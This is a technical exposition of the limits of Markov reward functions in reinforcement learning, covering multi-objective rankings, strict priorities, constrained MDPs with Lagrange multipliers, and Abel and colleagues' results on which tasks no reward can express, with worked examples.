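Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied rules that rank all policies by their expected returns on k objectives, J₁ … J_k. A single Markov reward expresses such a rule if it ranks all policies the same way, with the same states, actions, transitions, starting conditions and discount factor. They proved that a Markov reward can express the rule only if some weighted sum of the objectives' rewards can.

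The proof describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later occasions less weight. A policy's expected return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by a reward. If a single reward R reproduces the rule, then two policies with the same J₁ … J_k must also have the same return under R. Policies can shift their counts slightly in every direction the environment allows, so whenever such a shift leaves J₁ … J_k unchanged, the return under R must also stay the same. This is possible only if the return under R is a weighted sum of J₁ … J_k, possibly plus a constant.

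Someone who values balance on average scores both extreme jobs 0 and a coin flip between them 5. But under any reward, the coin flip's expected return is halfway between the returns of the two jobs, so it can't be higher than both.

Skalse and Abate show that the same limit applies to ranking policies by their worst score, by how many thresholds they reach, or by strict priority among objectives. It also applies to maximising one objective while keeping another above a minimum. It does not apply in degenerate cases, such as when one objective always has the lowest score, so the others never matter.

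The theorem requires the reward to rank all policies correctly. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, as with the walk through the garden, a Markov reward is always enough, provided the policy picks a fixed action in each state. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones.

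Memory helps with some of these goals. If the state records the interest and pay collected so far, a reward at the end of the run equal to the lower total expresses balance in every run. Balance on average remains out of reach, because the argument about the coin applies to rewards with memory too. (Skalse and Abate prove separate limits for goals about risk and about what an agent could have done.)

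Even a weighted sum can fail to be a Markov reward if the objectives have different discount factors. Suppose interest has a discount factor of 0.9 and pay 0.5, with equal weights. At the start, 2 points of pay are worth more than 1 point of interest. Five steps later, the pay is worth about 0.06 (2 × 0.5⁵) and the interest about 0.59 (0.9⁵), so the agent should choose interest, even though only the time has changed. *Leveraging Structure to Represent Tasks in Sequential Decision Making*, a University of Toronto thesis, concludes that combining Markov objectives precisely may require a non-Markov reward.

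Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi about groups. If each member of a group maximises expected utility, the group does too, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Under those conditions, a parent, a teacher and a pupil with different ideas of doing well in school could combine those ideas only by agreeing on weights.

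### Strict priorities

Some people refuse to trade certain objectives for others. A driver might accept no extra risk of a crash, however much time it saved, and compare travel times only between equally safe routes. Such preferences are called lexicographic, after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

A small weight on the less important objective can approximate strict priority. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a paper on training search agents, adds an accuracy score for the answer to 0.25 times a score for progress in finding information. Both scores range from 0 to 1, so an answer with perfect accuracy always outranks one with zero accuracy. But an answer with an accuracy of 0.8 and full search progress scores 1.05, while a perfect answer with no search progress scores only 1.

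Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, identify which assumption behind a single reward these preferences violate. In the standard theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a person compares lotteries, which are outcomes with known probabilities. Four axioms guarantee that one number per outcome is enough:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
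- Transitivity: the preferences never go round in a circle.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both options, with the same probability, doesn't change which one the person prefers.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

In 1954 Hausner showed that representing preferences without the continuity axiom requires a list of numbers compared lexicographically, so later numbers matter only when earlier ones tie. Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called Safety First, which says that any chance of a particular disaster makes a lottery worse than every safe one. For example, a pleasant drive is better than a dull one if both are safe, but any risk of a fatal crash makes the pleasant drive worse than the safe dull one. These preferences violate continuity because no mixture of the pleasant drive and the crash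 is exactly as good as the dull drive.

They prove that two numbers are enough in this case, the probability of avoiding disaster and a value for everything else. If past events don't affect preferences about the future, the second number obeys a simple rule:

value now = (chance that the rest of the run is safe) × reward now + γ × value of the rest

At least one best policy then needs neither memory nor randomness, just as with an ordinary reward. In a known and fixed environment, a single reward may lead to the same best policy. Suppose ordinary returns range from 0 to 100, and the agent chooses among policies whose risks of disaster are either equal or at least 0.001 apart. A penalty of more than 100,000 for disaster always gives the safer policy the higher total. In an environment with smaller differences in risk, the same penalty may be too low.

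Shakerinava and colleagues concede that objectives that can't be traded off against each other may be uncommon in practice. A driver who put safety strictly first would take a detour of any length to reduce the risk of a crash by one in a billion. Strict priorities also make learning difficult, because the second objective matters only when options are equally risky, and risks estimated from experience are almost never exactly equal. They mention an earlier algorithm that helps by allowing some slack in each objective, but it gives up strict priority.

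### "Reward is enough" and the reply

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton propose that all the abilities of intelligence can be understood as serving to maximise reward, a single number. In passages that Vamplew and colleagues quote, they argue that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They prefer a general method to methods designed for multiple objectives, since solving the general problem also solves the special cases. They also think a simple reward could produce general intelligence in a rich enough world. For example, an agent rewarded for each round pebble it collects might learn to understand tides, use tools and persuade people to help.

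Vamplew and colleagues reply that the general case is a list of rewards, since a single reward is a list with one entry. Weights can't select every good compromise, and no single number can represent strict priorities. They also argue that separate rewards make it easier to adapt when priorities change. An agent that receives only the total has to learn again, whereas one that receives each reward can learn policies for many weightings in advance.

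Some of their evidence is biological. Evolution selects for reproduction, but animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and pain. Pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. They reject the idea that dopamine is the brain's single reward, because it signals the difference between expected and actual reward. They accept that one reward is enough for some abilities, including imitation, and that an agent might develop separate internal rewards on its own, but they consider it more practical to build these in. They compare the pebble collector to the thought experiment about an AI that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. They expect an agent with several explicit objectives to be safer and better able to explain its choices.

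The two sides are partly answering different questions. Maximising one reward might well produce intelligence even if some goals don't fit into one reward. Silver and colleagues are right that a single number can represent weighted combinations, but the balanced job shows that this doesn't cover every trade-off. Vamplew and colleagues' point about generality is also incomplete, because a list of rewards doesn't rank policies until someone adds a rule for combining them. Given such a rule, a single reward with memory can express many of these goals, though not balance on average or strict priorities. Vamplew and colleagues' argument about changing priorities doesn't depend on any of this and is a good practical reason to keep objectives separate.

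### Choosing the weights

Weights can be hard for people to choose. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, describe planners who could speed up public transport with a new train line that spoils a beautiful view. Putting a weight on beauty in advance means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which is often harder than choosing between actual plans. Roijers and colleagues suggest computing a set of policies that includes a best one for every weighting, then letting people choose from that set.

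*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) defends linear weights as easy to interpret and fit. Its method first reduces a list of wishes to fundamental objectives. Avoiding traffic and roadworks, for example, both become saving time. The designer then finds something measurable for each objective, such as the length of a trip, and fits the weights by asking people to compare invented trips. A person who would pay $3 to save ten minutes values a minute at more than 30 cents. If they refuse to pay $6, the value is below 60 cents, and the next question can offer the ten minutes for $4.50. With two objectives, each question can halve the range, so ten questions narrow it about a thousandfold.

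Each question divides the range of weights still possible, so the answers can never contradict each other, and a careless answer can rule out the right weights without anyone noticing. The method assumes that people can always choose. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) propose letting them answer that two runs are incomparable, for instance when one is faster and the other safer. This differs from finding them equally good, because a small raise would settle the choice between two equally good jobs but might not settle it between two jobs that someone can't compare. A weighted sum can't represent incomparability, because it gives every run a single score. But Drago and colleagues also prove that, with two or more objectives, any model that handles these answers sensibly loses convexity, the property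 that keeps a fitting algorithm from getting stuck on a poor solution.

For goals that a weighted sum can't express, Shi and Knox put the non-linear part into the features, the measured quantities that the weights multiply. For the job search, a designer could add "the lower of interest and pay" as a feature and give it all the weight. The balanced job then scores 4 and the extreme jobs 0. This works if the designer measures the feature over the whole run, as Shi and Knox do. Mertens and colleagues point out that features added up step by step can express balance at every step, but generally not balance over a run or on average. They also note that with a separate feature for every state, weights can express any reward that depends only on the state, but the weights are then a list of rewards, one for each state, and no longer easy to interpret.

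## Limits that apply to a whole run

A weight puts a price on an objective, but people often have a budget in mind instead. A trip must cost no more than $500, or a battery has to last until evening. The standard format for such goals is the constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP, and the basic reference on it is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It adds a cost function to an ordinary MDP, which assigns a number to each step just as the reward does, and a limit on the total:

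maximise the expected total reward, among policies whose expected total cost is at most d

A designer can add more costs, each with its own limit, or limit the average cost per step. Skalse and Abate's theorem implies that a single Markov reward can't rank all policies according to these limits, except in degenerate cases. Sometimes it can't even single out the best policy.

### Working 30 percent of the time

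Suppose an agent has one state and two actions. Working gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while resting gives 0 for both. The average cost per step may not exceed 0.3. An agent without memory can choose only the probability p of working. Its average reward and average cost are both p, so its best policy is to work with probability 0.3 at each step.

A Markov reward for this world consists of two numbers, x for work and y for rest, and the average reward is px + (1 − p)y. The agent should always work if x is larger and always rest if y is larger. If they are equal, every p is equally good, so no choice of x and y makes p = 0.3 the only optimum.

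Designers usually handle the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price on cost. The agent maximises

reward − λ × (cost − limit)

and after each round of training the algorithm adjusts the price:

new λ = old λ + η × (measured cost − limit), but never below 0

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises when the agent overspends and falls when it underspends. If η is 0.5 and the agent switches completely to whichever action is better at the current price, training goes like this:

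| Round | λ | Work is worth 1 − λ | Agent's choice | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | work | +0.35 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.65 | work | +0.35 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | work | +0.35 |
| 4 | 1.05 | −0.05 | rest | −0.15 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | work | +0.35 |
| 6 | 1.25 | −0.25 | rest | −0.15 |

The Lagrange multiplier keeps crossing 1, and the agent switches policies each time. Averaged over many rounds, the agent works about 30 percent of the time, but none of the individual policies works that often. Practical algorithms change the policy gradually, which makes the jumps smaller but doesn't always stop the swings.

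*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes the multiplier method as guaranteed to reach the optimal policy with unlimited data, because constrained MDPs have a "zero duality gap". This means that with the right multiplier, the best penalised score equals the best reward available within the limit. In the example, the right multiplier is 1 and both numbers are 0.3. But with that multiplier every policy scores p − (p − 0.3) = 0.3, including the one that always works, so a zero gap doesn't guarantee that maximising the penalised score gives the optimal policy.

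Penalizing only the excess works better. The algorithm P3O, which *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the fixed-penalty methods, comes with a proof that a large enough finite penalty of this kind is exact. Suppose each unit of average cost above 0.3 subtracts 2 points. Working 30 percent of the time then scores 0.3, always working scores −0.4 and always resting scores 0, so the mix is now the only optimum. But this penalty isn't a reward in the usual sense, because it depends on the average over many steps, and a single step isn't enough to tell whether the agent is over the limit.

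### Szepesvári's argument

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right multipliers turn a constrained problem into an ordinary one. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that picks a fixed action in each state, so a solver may return such a policy. In some constrained MDPs, every such policy is worse than the best randomized one. There, the combined reward can only make the right policy tie with many wrong ones. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who chooses uniformly at random, every strategy breaks even on average, but only the uniform strategy is safe once the opponent adapts.

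A second example has two states, left and right, and only the first step counts. On the left, the agent can stay, which earns 0 on both objectives, or move right, which earns 1 on the main objective and −1 on the second. On the right, it can only stay, which earns 1 on both. The second objective must average at least 0 across runs. If every run starts on the left, the agent is never allowed to move. If a quarter of the runs start on the right, their scores raise the average enough for the agent to move in a third of the runs that start on the left. What the agent should do on the left therefore depends on how often runs start on the right. In an ordinary MDP, the best action in a state never depends on where runs start. This dependence is also an odd model of what people want, since few passengers would accept a riskier drive because other passengers had started from a safer street.

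Random policies can also be hard to defend. Szepesvári mentions a website that rolls dice to choose what each customer sees, which raises questions of accountability. But if the designer allows only policies that take a fixed action in each state, finding out whether any policy meets the limits becomes NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. The proof uses the problem of finding a round trip that visits each of N cities exactly once. The agent earns 1 whenever it leaves home, and two limits together require its discounted return to be exactly 1 + γ^N + γ^2N + …, the value of coming home every N steps. A fixed policy can achieve this only by following such a round trip. If random policies are allowed and there is a single discount factor, the problem becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities, which is much easier to solve.

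Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis "appears to be limiting" for problems with limits of this kind. Methods for single rewards are still useful because they can train the policy while another procedure adjusts the multipliers. Szepesvári recommends adjusting the multipliers faster than the policy. In a simulation with one state and two actions, this converged slowly, with oscillations. Adjusting the policy faster, which Szepesvári found in nearly all the papers using two speeds, left the policy swinging between extremes.

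The formal result compares problems with the same states and actions, so it leaves open whether the reward hypothesis holds when a reward may depend on the whole history. Even such a reward cannot express a limit on an average, for the same reason as with the coin toss between two jobs. No expected return can rank a mixture above both of its parts, but under the limit of 0.3, working in 30 percent of runs and resting in the others is better than always resting or always working.

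### On average, in every run, or in most runs

A sentence such as "spend no more than 10" can mean at least three things. It can require that the average over many runs stays within 10, that every run does, or that the probability of going over is small. A policy that spends 0 in nine runs out of ten and 100 in the tenth averages exactly 10, so it meets the first requirement but not the second. It also fails the third if the allowed probability is 5 percent, as in the table, because it goes over in 10 percent of runs.

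| Cost of the policy | Average at most 10? | Every run at most 10? | Over 10 in at most 5% of runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in nine runs out of ten, 100 in the tenth | yes | no | no, 10% |
| 10 in every run | yes | yes | yes |
| 0 in 99 runs out of 100, 10,000 in the last | no, 100 | no | yes, 1% |

A limit on average cost can be met despite a bad run if enough other runs have low costs. A limit on the probability of a breach doesn't account for the breach's size. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups probability limits with measures of how bad the worst runs are, and places both between hard limits at every step and limits on expected cost.

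The three readings also need different formats. A limit on every run needs memory of the cost so far, so that a reward can penalise a breach. Forbidding any chance of a breach is a strict priority, so the penalty has to be large enough for the particular environment, as with the risk of a crash. A limit on the probability of a breach also needs memory, to detect the breach, and then becomes an average limit on a cost of 1 for each run that goes over. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) uses this approach. Whether a run has ever left the safe region depends on its whole trajectory, so the paper adds a record of this to the state, which turns the problem into a constrained MDP.

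### Keeping the running cost in the state

Suppose the agent that works or rests has runs of ten steps and a total cost limit of 3 per run. Working 30 percent of the time at random costs 3 on average, but about 35 percent of runs cost more. Now suppose the state includes the cost so far, from 0 to 3, and the reward for work becomes −1 once the cost has reached 3. With a discount factor between 0 and 1, the only optimal policy is to work in the first three steps and then rest. The agent earns 3 in total, as the random policy does on average, but no run goes over the limit. The agent no longer needs to act randomly, and an ordinary reward is enough, but the problem now has four states instead of one.

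Memory can replace chance here because the agent can spread its work over ten steps. *ProSh* (2025) gives a small example where memory can't do this. The limit on average cost is 0.5, and the best policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, for an average cost and reward of 0.5 each. One possible run has a cost above 0.5, so a method that keeps each run within the limit would never find this policy. That method is too strict unless the person meant the limit to apply to every run, not just the average.

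Several methods track the remaining budget. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes Sauté RL (2022), which adds the remaining budget to the state and aims to respect the limit with probability 1. Its companion Simmer changes the size of the budget during training. In *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), the set of safe actions depends on the remaining budget, so an action may be safe early in a run and unsafe later.

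With discounting, that method has to divide the remaining budget by γ at each step. If γ = 0.9 and the budget is 10, an agent that uses 1 has (10 − 1) / 0.9 = 10 left. It can therefore use 1 per step forever, which would empty any real battery, so a limit on battery use has to apply to the undiscounted total.

### Lockdowns under two limits

In *EpidemiOptim*, Colas, Hejblum and colleagues (2021) made limits part of the goal given to an agent. They simulated a year of COVID-19 in the region around Paris, with about 12.3 million people and somewhat different epidemic parameters in each run. Every week, the agent decided whether to impose a lockdown, weighing deaths against lost economic output. Its state included the running totals of both.

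A goal consisted of a weight β on the economy (with 1 − β on health) and upper limits on deaths and economic loss. During training, the program drew β at random and, half the time, also drew a limit of either 1,000 to 62,000 deaths or €20 billion to €160 billion. Two neural networks predicted future deaths and losses, and a further network for each limit predicted how many future steps would violate it. The agent discarded actions with one or more predicted violations and chose the remaining action with the best weighted sum of predicted deaths and losses. If no action was left, it chose the one with the fewest predicted violations. Colas, Hejblum and colleagues preferred this to the usual large penalty because a network may struggle to learn the sudden jumps that a penalty creates.

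They show one run for each of five goals:

| β | Limits | Economic loss | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none in effect | €80.8 billion | 297 |
| 0.3 | loss of €55 billion | €42.7 billion | 45,278 |
| 0.7 | none in effect | €1.7 billion | 54,604 |
| 0.7 | 30,500 deaths | €78.4 billion | 27,214 |
| 0.3 | €55 billion and 15,000 deaths | €68.6 billion | 15,114 |

The same trained agent changed its behaviour when the limits changed, and it respected each single limit, though not always in a good way. In the fourth run it lost almost as much money as in the first, with about 90 times as many deaths. An agent without limits in the same study had 1,301 deaths and lost €59.8 billion in one run, although comparisons between runs are rough because the epidemics differ. For the last goal, Colas, Hejblum and colleagues say that no good solution exists and that the agent kept to the limit on deaths,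 but it exceeded that limit too, by 114. Single runs can't show how reliably the agent respects its limits.

The filter is also looser than the stated goal, because the designers set a maximum number of violations for a run, but the agent limits only the average number. An action with a 20 percent chance of four violations has an expected count of 0.8, so the agent may take it.

Another algorithm in the study scored each lockdown policy by its average outcomes over 30 simulated epidemics. One policy averaged close to 30,000 deaths, but individual epidemics ended with either more than 50,000 deaths or fewer than 1,000. A government that set a limit of 35,000 deaths could approve this policy based on its average, yet deaths would exceed the limit in about half of all epidemics.

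### A power budget in watts

Limits are often easier to write than weights. Wang, Tao and Liu (2026), in *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated underwater vehicles in three ways: with a reward for the task alone, with a fixed-weight bonus for gentle actions, and with a Lagrange multiplier that enforced a budget for average power in watts. They tested three vehicles on four tasks. In all 12 combinations, the vehicles with a budget used the least power, 14 to 65 percent less than those trained on the task alone. When the task was to reach a position and hold it, they measured:

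| Vehicle | Task reward only | Fixed weight | Power budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueROV | 2,196 W, 80% success | 1,935 W, 72% | 1,636 W, 79% |
| BlueROV-Heavy | 1,612 W, 100% | 1,544 W, 99% | 1,103 W, 100% |
| Hybrid air and water vehicle | 1,908 W, 71% | 2,029 W, 18% | 751 W, 56% |

For the hybrid vehicle, the fixed weight increased power use and ruined performance. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that a budget works better than a penalty. The comparison is not quite fair, because the fixed weight applied to the size of the commands while the budget applied to measured power. A fixed weight on measured power would have been a better test. They also acknowledge that a budget makes no new trade-offs possible and only changes how a designer selects one. The budget's main advantage is therefore that a designer can specify watts in advance instead of searching for a unitless weight.

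The budget applies to the average over a batch of runs, and the method does not limit how much individual runs vary. For BlueROV-Heavy, runs averaged 1,103 watts with a standard deviation of 277 watts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may exceed its limit while the multiplier is still adapting, so physical robots often need separate safeguards.

In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of multiplier to a child-sized walking robot and tested it on real hardware. Their robot used about 2.3 times less energy than one trained with an ordinary weighted reward and about six times less than one with a conventional planning controller. They still had to search for the energy limit step by step, but each value they tried had a physical meaning.

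### Walking fast on a fixed budget

Suppose a robot should walk as far as possible in ten minutes on 40 units of energy, and each minute uses energy equal to the square of its speed. The robot should walk at a steady speed of 2, because a minute at speed 1 and a minute at speed 3 use 10 units, while two minutes at speed 2 cover the same distance with 8. A fixed penalty on energy is enough to express this, since the reward "speed minus 0.25 times energy" is 1 at speed 2 and lower at every other speed. But if the robot has only two gaits, with speeds 1 and 3, both score 0.75, so the reward doesn't favor either one, as with working and resting.

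The energy penalty also stops working when conditions vary. On smooth ground, where every speed takes half the energy, each unit of energy takes the robot further, so with the same penalty it speeds up to 4. It uses 8 units a minute and stops after five minutes, having covered a distance of 20. At a steady speed of about 2.8, it would have lasted the full ten minutes and covered 28. If half the runs are on smooth ground, a multiplier can raise the penalty to about 0.31, which brings average use down to 40 units. But the robot then uses about 27 units on ordinary ground and 53 on smooth ground, so half the runs exceed the budget.

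For a battery, the limit has to hold in every run. The designer can add the remaining energy and time to the state, reward distance, and have the robot stop when the energy runs out. This is an ordinary Markov reward with no penalty weight to tune, and it expresses the goal on any terrain. The robot has to learn how to pace itself for each combination of energy and time, which takes more training than learning one speed. A running total also records only how much energy the robot has used, not the order of events, so the designer can't use it to check an instruction such as "recharge before crossing the bridge".

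## Tasks that no Markov reward can express

An instruction such as "recharge before crossing the bridge" makes the value of a step depend on earlier steps, and a Markov reward can't reflect that unless the state records them. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied how far this limitation extends. They imagine a designer, Alice, who must decide on a task and then find a signal that gets a learning agent, Bob, to do it. Bob maximises whatever reward Alice gives him, but reward is only a candidate for the signal. Alice can define the task in any terms she likes, and she may know far more about the environment than Bob can perceive.

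They therefore needed descriptions of tasks that don't already contain rewards. A target isn't detailed enough. In a textbook grid world with a goal square and a fire square, "reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether walking into the fire is worse than staying at the start forever. Alice can state her task in three ways that allow more detail:

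| Task | What Alice writes down | When a reward realises the task |
|---|---|---|
| Set of acceptable policies | which policies are acceptable | all acceptable policies have the same expected return, and every other policy has a lower one |
| Ordering of policies | which of two policies is better, or that they are equal, for as many pairs as she likes | the expected returns agree with every comparison |
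| Ordering of trajectories | the same comparisons for runs of a fixed length | the returns of the runs agree with every comparison |

An ordering of trajectories can include a fallback, such as reaching a halfway point within 20 steps if the agent doesn't reach the goal safely within 30. For sets of policies, Abel and colleagues also consider a looser version, in which acceptable policies may have different returns as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable policy.

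The environment has finitely many states and actions and includes the discount factor. Each policy assigns one fixed action to each state, and returns are measured from a single starting state. It doesn't matter whether a reward helps Bob learn quickly.

### Soup or pasta

Suppose Bob chooses soup or pasta at lunch, then chooses between them again at dinner, after which the run ends. The state records only which meal it is, and dinner follows lunch whatever he eats. Alice wants variety, so she accepts soup and pasta in either order, but not the same dish twice.

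A Markov reward for this day consists of four numbers, one for each dish at each meal. With L for the rewards at lunch and D for those at dinner, the returns are:

soup, pasta: L_soup + γD_pasta

pasta, soup: L_pasta + γD_soup

soup, soup: L_soup + γD_soup

pasta, pasta: L_pasta + γD_pasta

The returns of the two acceptable policies, soup then pasta and pasta then soup, add up to L_soup + L_pasta + γ(D_soup + D_pasta). The returns of the two unacceptable policies, soup twice and pasta twice, have the same sum. If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, their sum would be higher too, so no choice of the four rewards works. For example, suppose γ is 0.9, soup at lunch and pasta at dinner each earn 1, and the other two choices earn 0. Soup then pasta earns 1.9, but pasta then soup earns 0, which is less than soup twice (1) or pasta twice (0.9).

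The original example has two states, two actions and runs that never end. If the actions don't affect the transitions, every policy visits each state equally often, and the same sums rule out a reward. Abel and colleagues state that no other transitions or discount factor would make a reward possible. To see why, suppose both acceptable policies are optimal. If both visit both states, each action must be optimal in each state, so the unacceptable combinations of actions are optimal too. If one never visits the second state, changing its action there gives an unacceptable policy with the same return.

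This case covers all three kinds of task because Alice can also state the same wish as a comparison of policies or of two-step runs. It therefore proves their main theorem, that for each kind there is an environment and a task in it that no Markov reward can realise.

The looser version can express some tasks that the strict version cannot. Suppose Alice objects only to pasta twice. The strict version fails because any reward that gives the other three policies equal returns also gives pasta twice that return. Under the looser version, a reward of 1 for soup at either meal is enough. The three acceptable policies then have returns of 1.9, 1 and 0.9, and pasta twice has a return of 0.

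### Round the block in either direction

In a blog post with the same title, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) give a more natural example. Bob starts in the corner of a grid with an obstacle in the middle, and Alice wants him to go all the way round, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way he was going, which can't be inferred from his position.

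Skalse and Abate give a general test for such cases in an appendix. A set of policies is the set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if someone can list the allowed actions for each state, at least one per state, so that the set contains exactly the policies that stick to the lists. If the lists exist, a reward of 0 for every allowed action and −1 for every other action does the job. Conversely, all optimal policies share the same values for actions, so the allowed actions are simply those with the highest value in each state. (If a policy can avoid some states, the test applies to behaviour that is optimal from every state, not just from the start.)

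For the trip round the block, the list for each square has to contain both directions. But these lists also allow a policy that goes clockwise from the corner and counterclockwise from the next square, so Bob moves back and forth between the two squares forever.

"Always go in the same direction" fails for the same reason. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, so every square's list must contain all four moves. On a grid of nine squares, these lists allow 4^9 = 262,144 policies, nearly all of which change direction. This failure depends partly on judging policies rather than runs. If Bob always starts in the middle of an open grid, a reward can give 0 for any move from the start, 0 for moving left on the squares directly to the left of it, likewise for the other three directions, and −1 for everything else. The best runs are then exactly the straight ones, because Bob's position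 on these squares shows which way he set out. This method doesn't work for the trip round the block, because the two routes use the same squares.

The test also applies to policies that act randomly. To play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, Bob needs all three moves on the list, but then the list also allows him to play rock every time. So, as with the agent that should work 30 percent of the time, no Markov reward can make the random policy the only optimal one.

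### A restaurant Bob never visits

In another counterexample, the steady-state case by Abel and colleagues, the only acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one in a state that neither reaches. Similarly, suppose Alice wants Bob to eat soup at home and pasta in a restaurant, but he never goes to the restaurant. A policy that orders soup there produces the same runs as one that orders pasta, so every reward gives both the same return.

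This is a weak objection to rewards, since nobody watching Bob could tell the two policies apart. Alice may still have a good reason to care about the difference, such as if Bob is a guard robot that has never encountered a fire but might one day. She can then change the environment so that a small share of runs start in the restaurant, or in the fire, and the rewards there will affect the expected return.

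### Finding a reward, or showing that none exists

Someone who already has a task and a complete model of the environment can check whether a reward exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the procedure has three steps:

1. List the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. For each policy in the set and on the fringe, write the expected return as a sum of the unknown rewards, each multiplied by the discounted count of how often the policy earns it.
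3. Look for rewards that give all acceptable policies the same return and every fringe policy a return lower by at least ε, and make ε as large as possible. If ε can be above zero, these rewards realise the task. Otherwise no Markov reward does.

Since the returns are linear in the unknown rewards, the last step is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. For the two meals, the fringe consists of soup twice and pasta twice. Adding the conditions for these two policies gives 2ε ≤ 0, so the procedure correctly finds that no reward exists.

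Checking the fringe is enough because Bob can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing one action at a time without lowering the return. If he starts from an unacceptable policy and ends at an acceptable one, he has to pass through the fringe, so the starting policy is no better than some fringe policy. With four states and three actions, there are 81 policies, but each has only eight neighbours, so the number of conditions stays small.

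The procedures for orderings are similar, and all three run in polynomial time, so the work grows moderately with the size of the input. But the input can be enormous. A grid with ten squares and four moves has more than a million policies, and Alice would have to compare many of them to describe a detailed ordering. The polynomial-time result also requires that rewards can take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that if rewards may only be 0 or 1 and depend only on the next state, finding a reward that fits an ordering of policies is NP-hard.

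Alice may want one reward that works in several environments. The procedure can handle this by combining the conditions from all of them, but there may be no common reward even when each environment has one that works. The proof uses two buildings with the same two rooms. In the first building, action 1 keeps Bob where he is and action 2 moves him to the other room. In the second building, the effects are reversed. Alice wants Bob to take action 1 in the first room and action 2 in the second. If the reward depends only on the room, the first room must have the higher reward in the first building and the second room must have it in the second building, so no single reward works in both.

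A reward that also depends on the action, with 0 for the action Alice wants in each room and −1 for the other, works in both buildings. So the example doesn't support Abel and colleagues' conclusion that Alice must know exactly which environment Bob will be in. They suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that depend on actions, but their proof doesn't cover such rewards.

### How common the failures are

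Abel and colleagues also measured how often a suitable reward exists in small, randomly generated environments. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and ran the procedure on each set. By default, the environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set contained two policies. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The looser version succeeded more often than the strict one, and success became rarer as the sets grew or their policies differed more.

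Skalse and Abate's test explains much of this. If every policy visits every state, a reward can make exactly two policies optimal only if they differ in a single state. Of the 3,240 possible pairs, 324, or 10 percent, meet this condition. For sets of three policies, the share falls to about 0.13 percent. These percentages don't apply to human goals, because hardly anyone would want a random set of policies. But the experiment shows that failures occur in more than a few contrived environments.

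In another experiment, Bob learned in the textbook grid world, where 35 percent of his moves slipped sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Under both, when Bob was next to the fire, he moved at right angles to the direction he needed to go and relied on slipping to make progress. Over 50 repetitions of 250 short runs each, an ordinary learning algorithm quickly found one of these policies when it used a reward designed by the procedure. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour.

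That comparison favours the designed reward, because the score measured how closely Bob's policy matched the two acceptable ones. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the two rewards convey different objectives and that the designed reward contains a lot of knowledge about the answer. A designer who can already write down the acceptable policies could give one to Bob directly. Bowling and colleagues similarly object that defining a goal as a set of behaviours leaves an intelligent agent little to work out.

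### Five conditions for a Markov reward

Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference ordering over distributions of histories. They ask what conditions these preferences must meet for a Markov reward to rank all policies in the same order. Their definition already excludes the restaurant example, because it requires two policies that produce identical histories to be equally good.

A Markov reward then exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. Four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms from the discussion of strict priorities, and Bowling and colleagues add temporal indifference. People can have preferences that break any of them:

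| Condition | Requirement | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | one option is better, or both are equally good | someone can't say whether a just verdict or a merciful one is better |
| Transitivity | preferences never go round in a circle | a job seeker prefers whichever of two jobs wins on more of three criteria |
| Independence | mixing the same third option into both doesn't change the preference | a parent with one sweet and two children would rather toss a coin than simply pick a child |
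| Continuity | some gamble between the best and the worst option is as good as the one in the middle | a driver accepts no extra risk of a crash, however small, to save time |
| Temporal indifference | putting the same step in front of two options doesn't reverse the preference between them | a diner wants whichever dish they didn't have at lunch |

The job seeker might score three jobs on pay, interest and commute as (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3). The second job beats the first on interest and commute, the third beats the second on pay and commute, and the first beats the third on pay and interest. Giving each job a single score cannot reproduce this circle. A person who notices the circle will probably want to resolve it, which makes transitivity the easiest of the five to accept.

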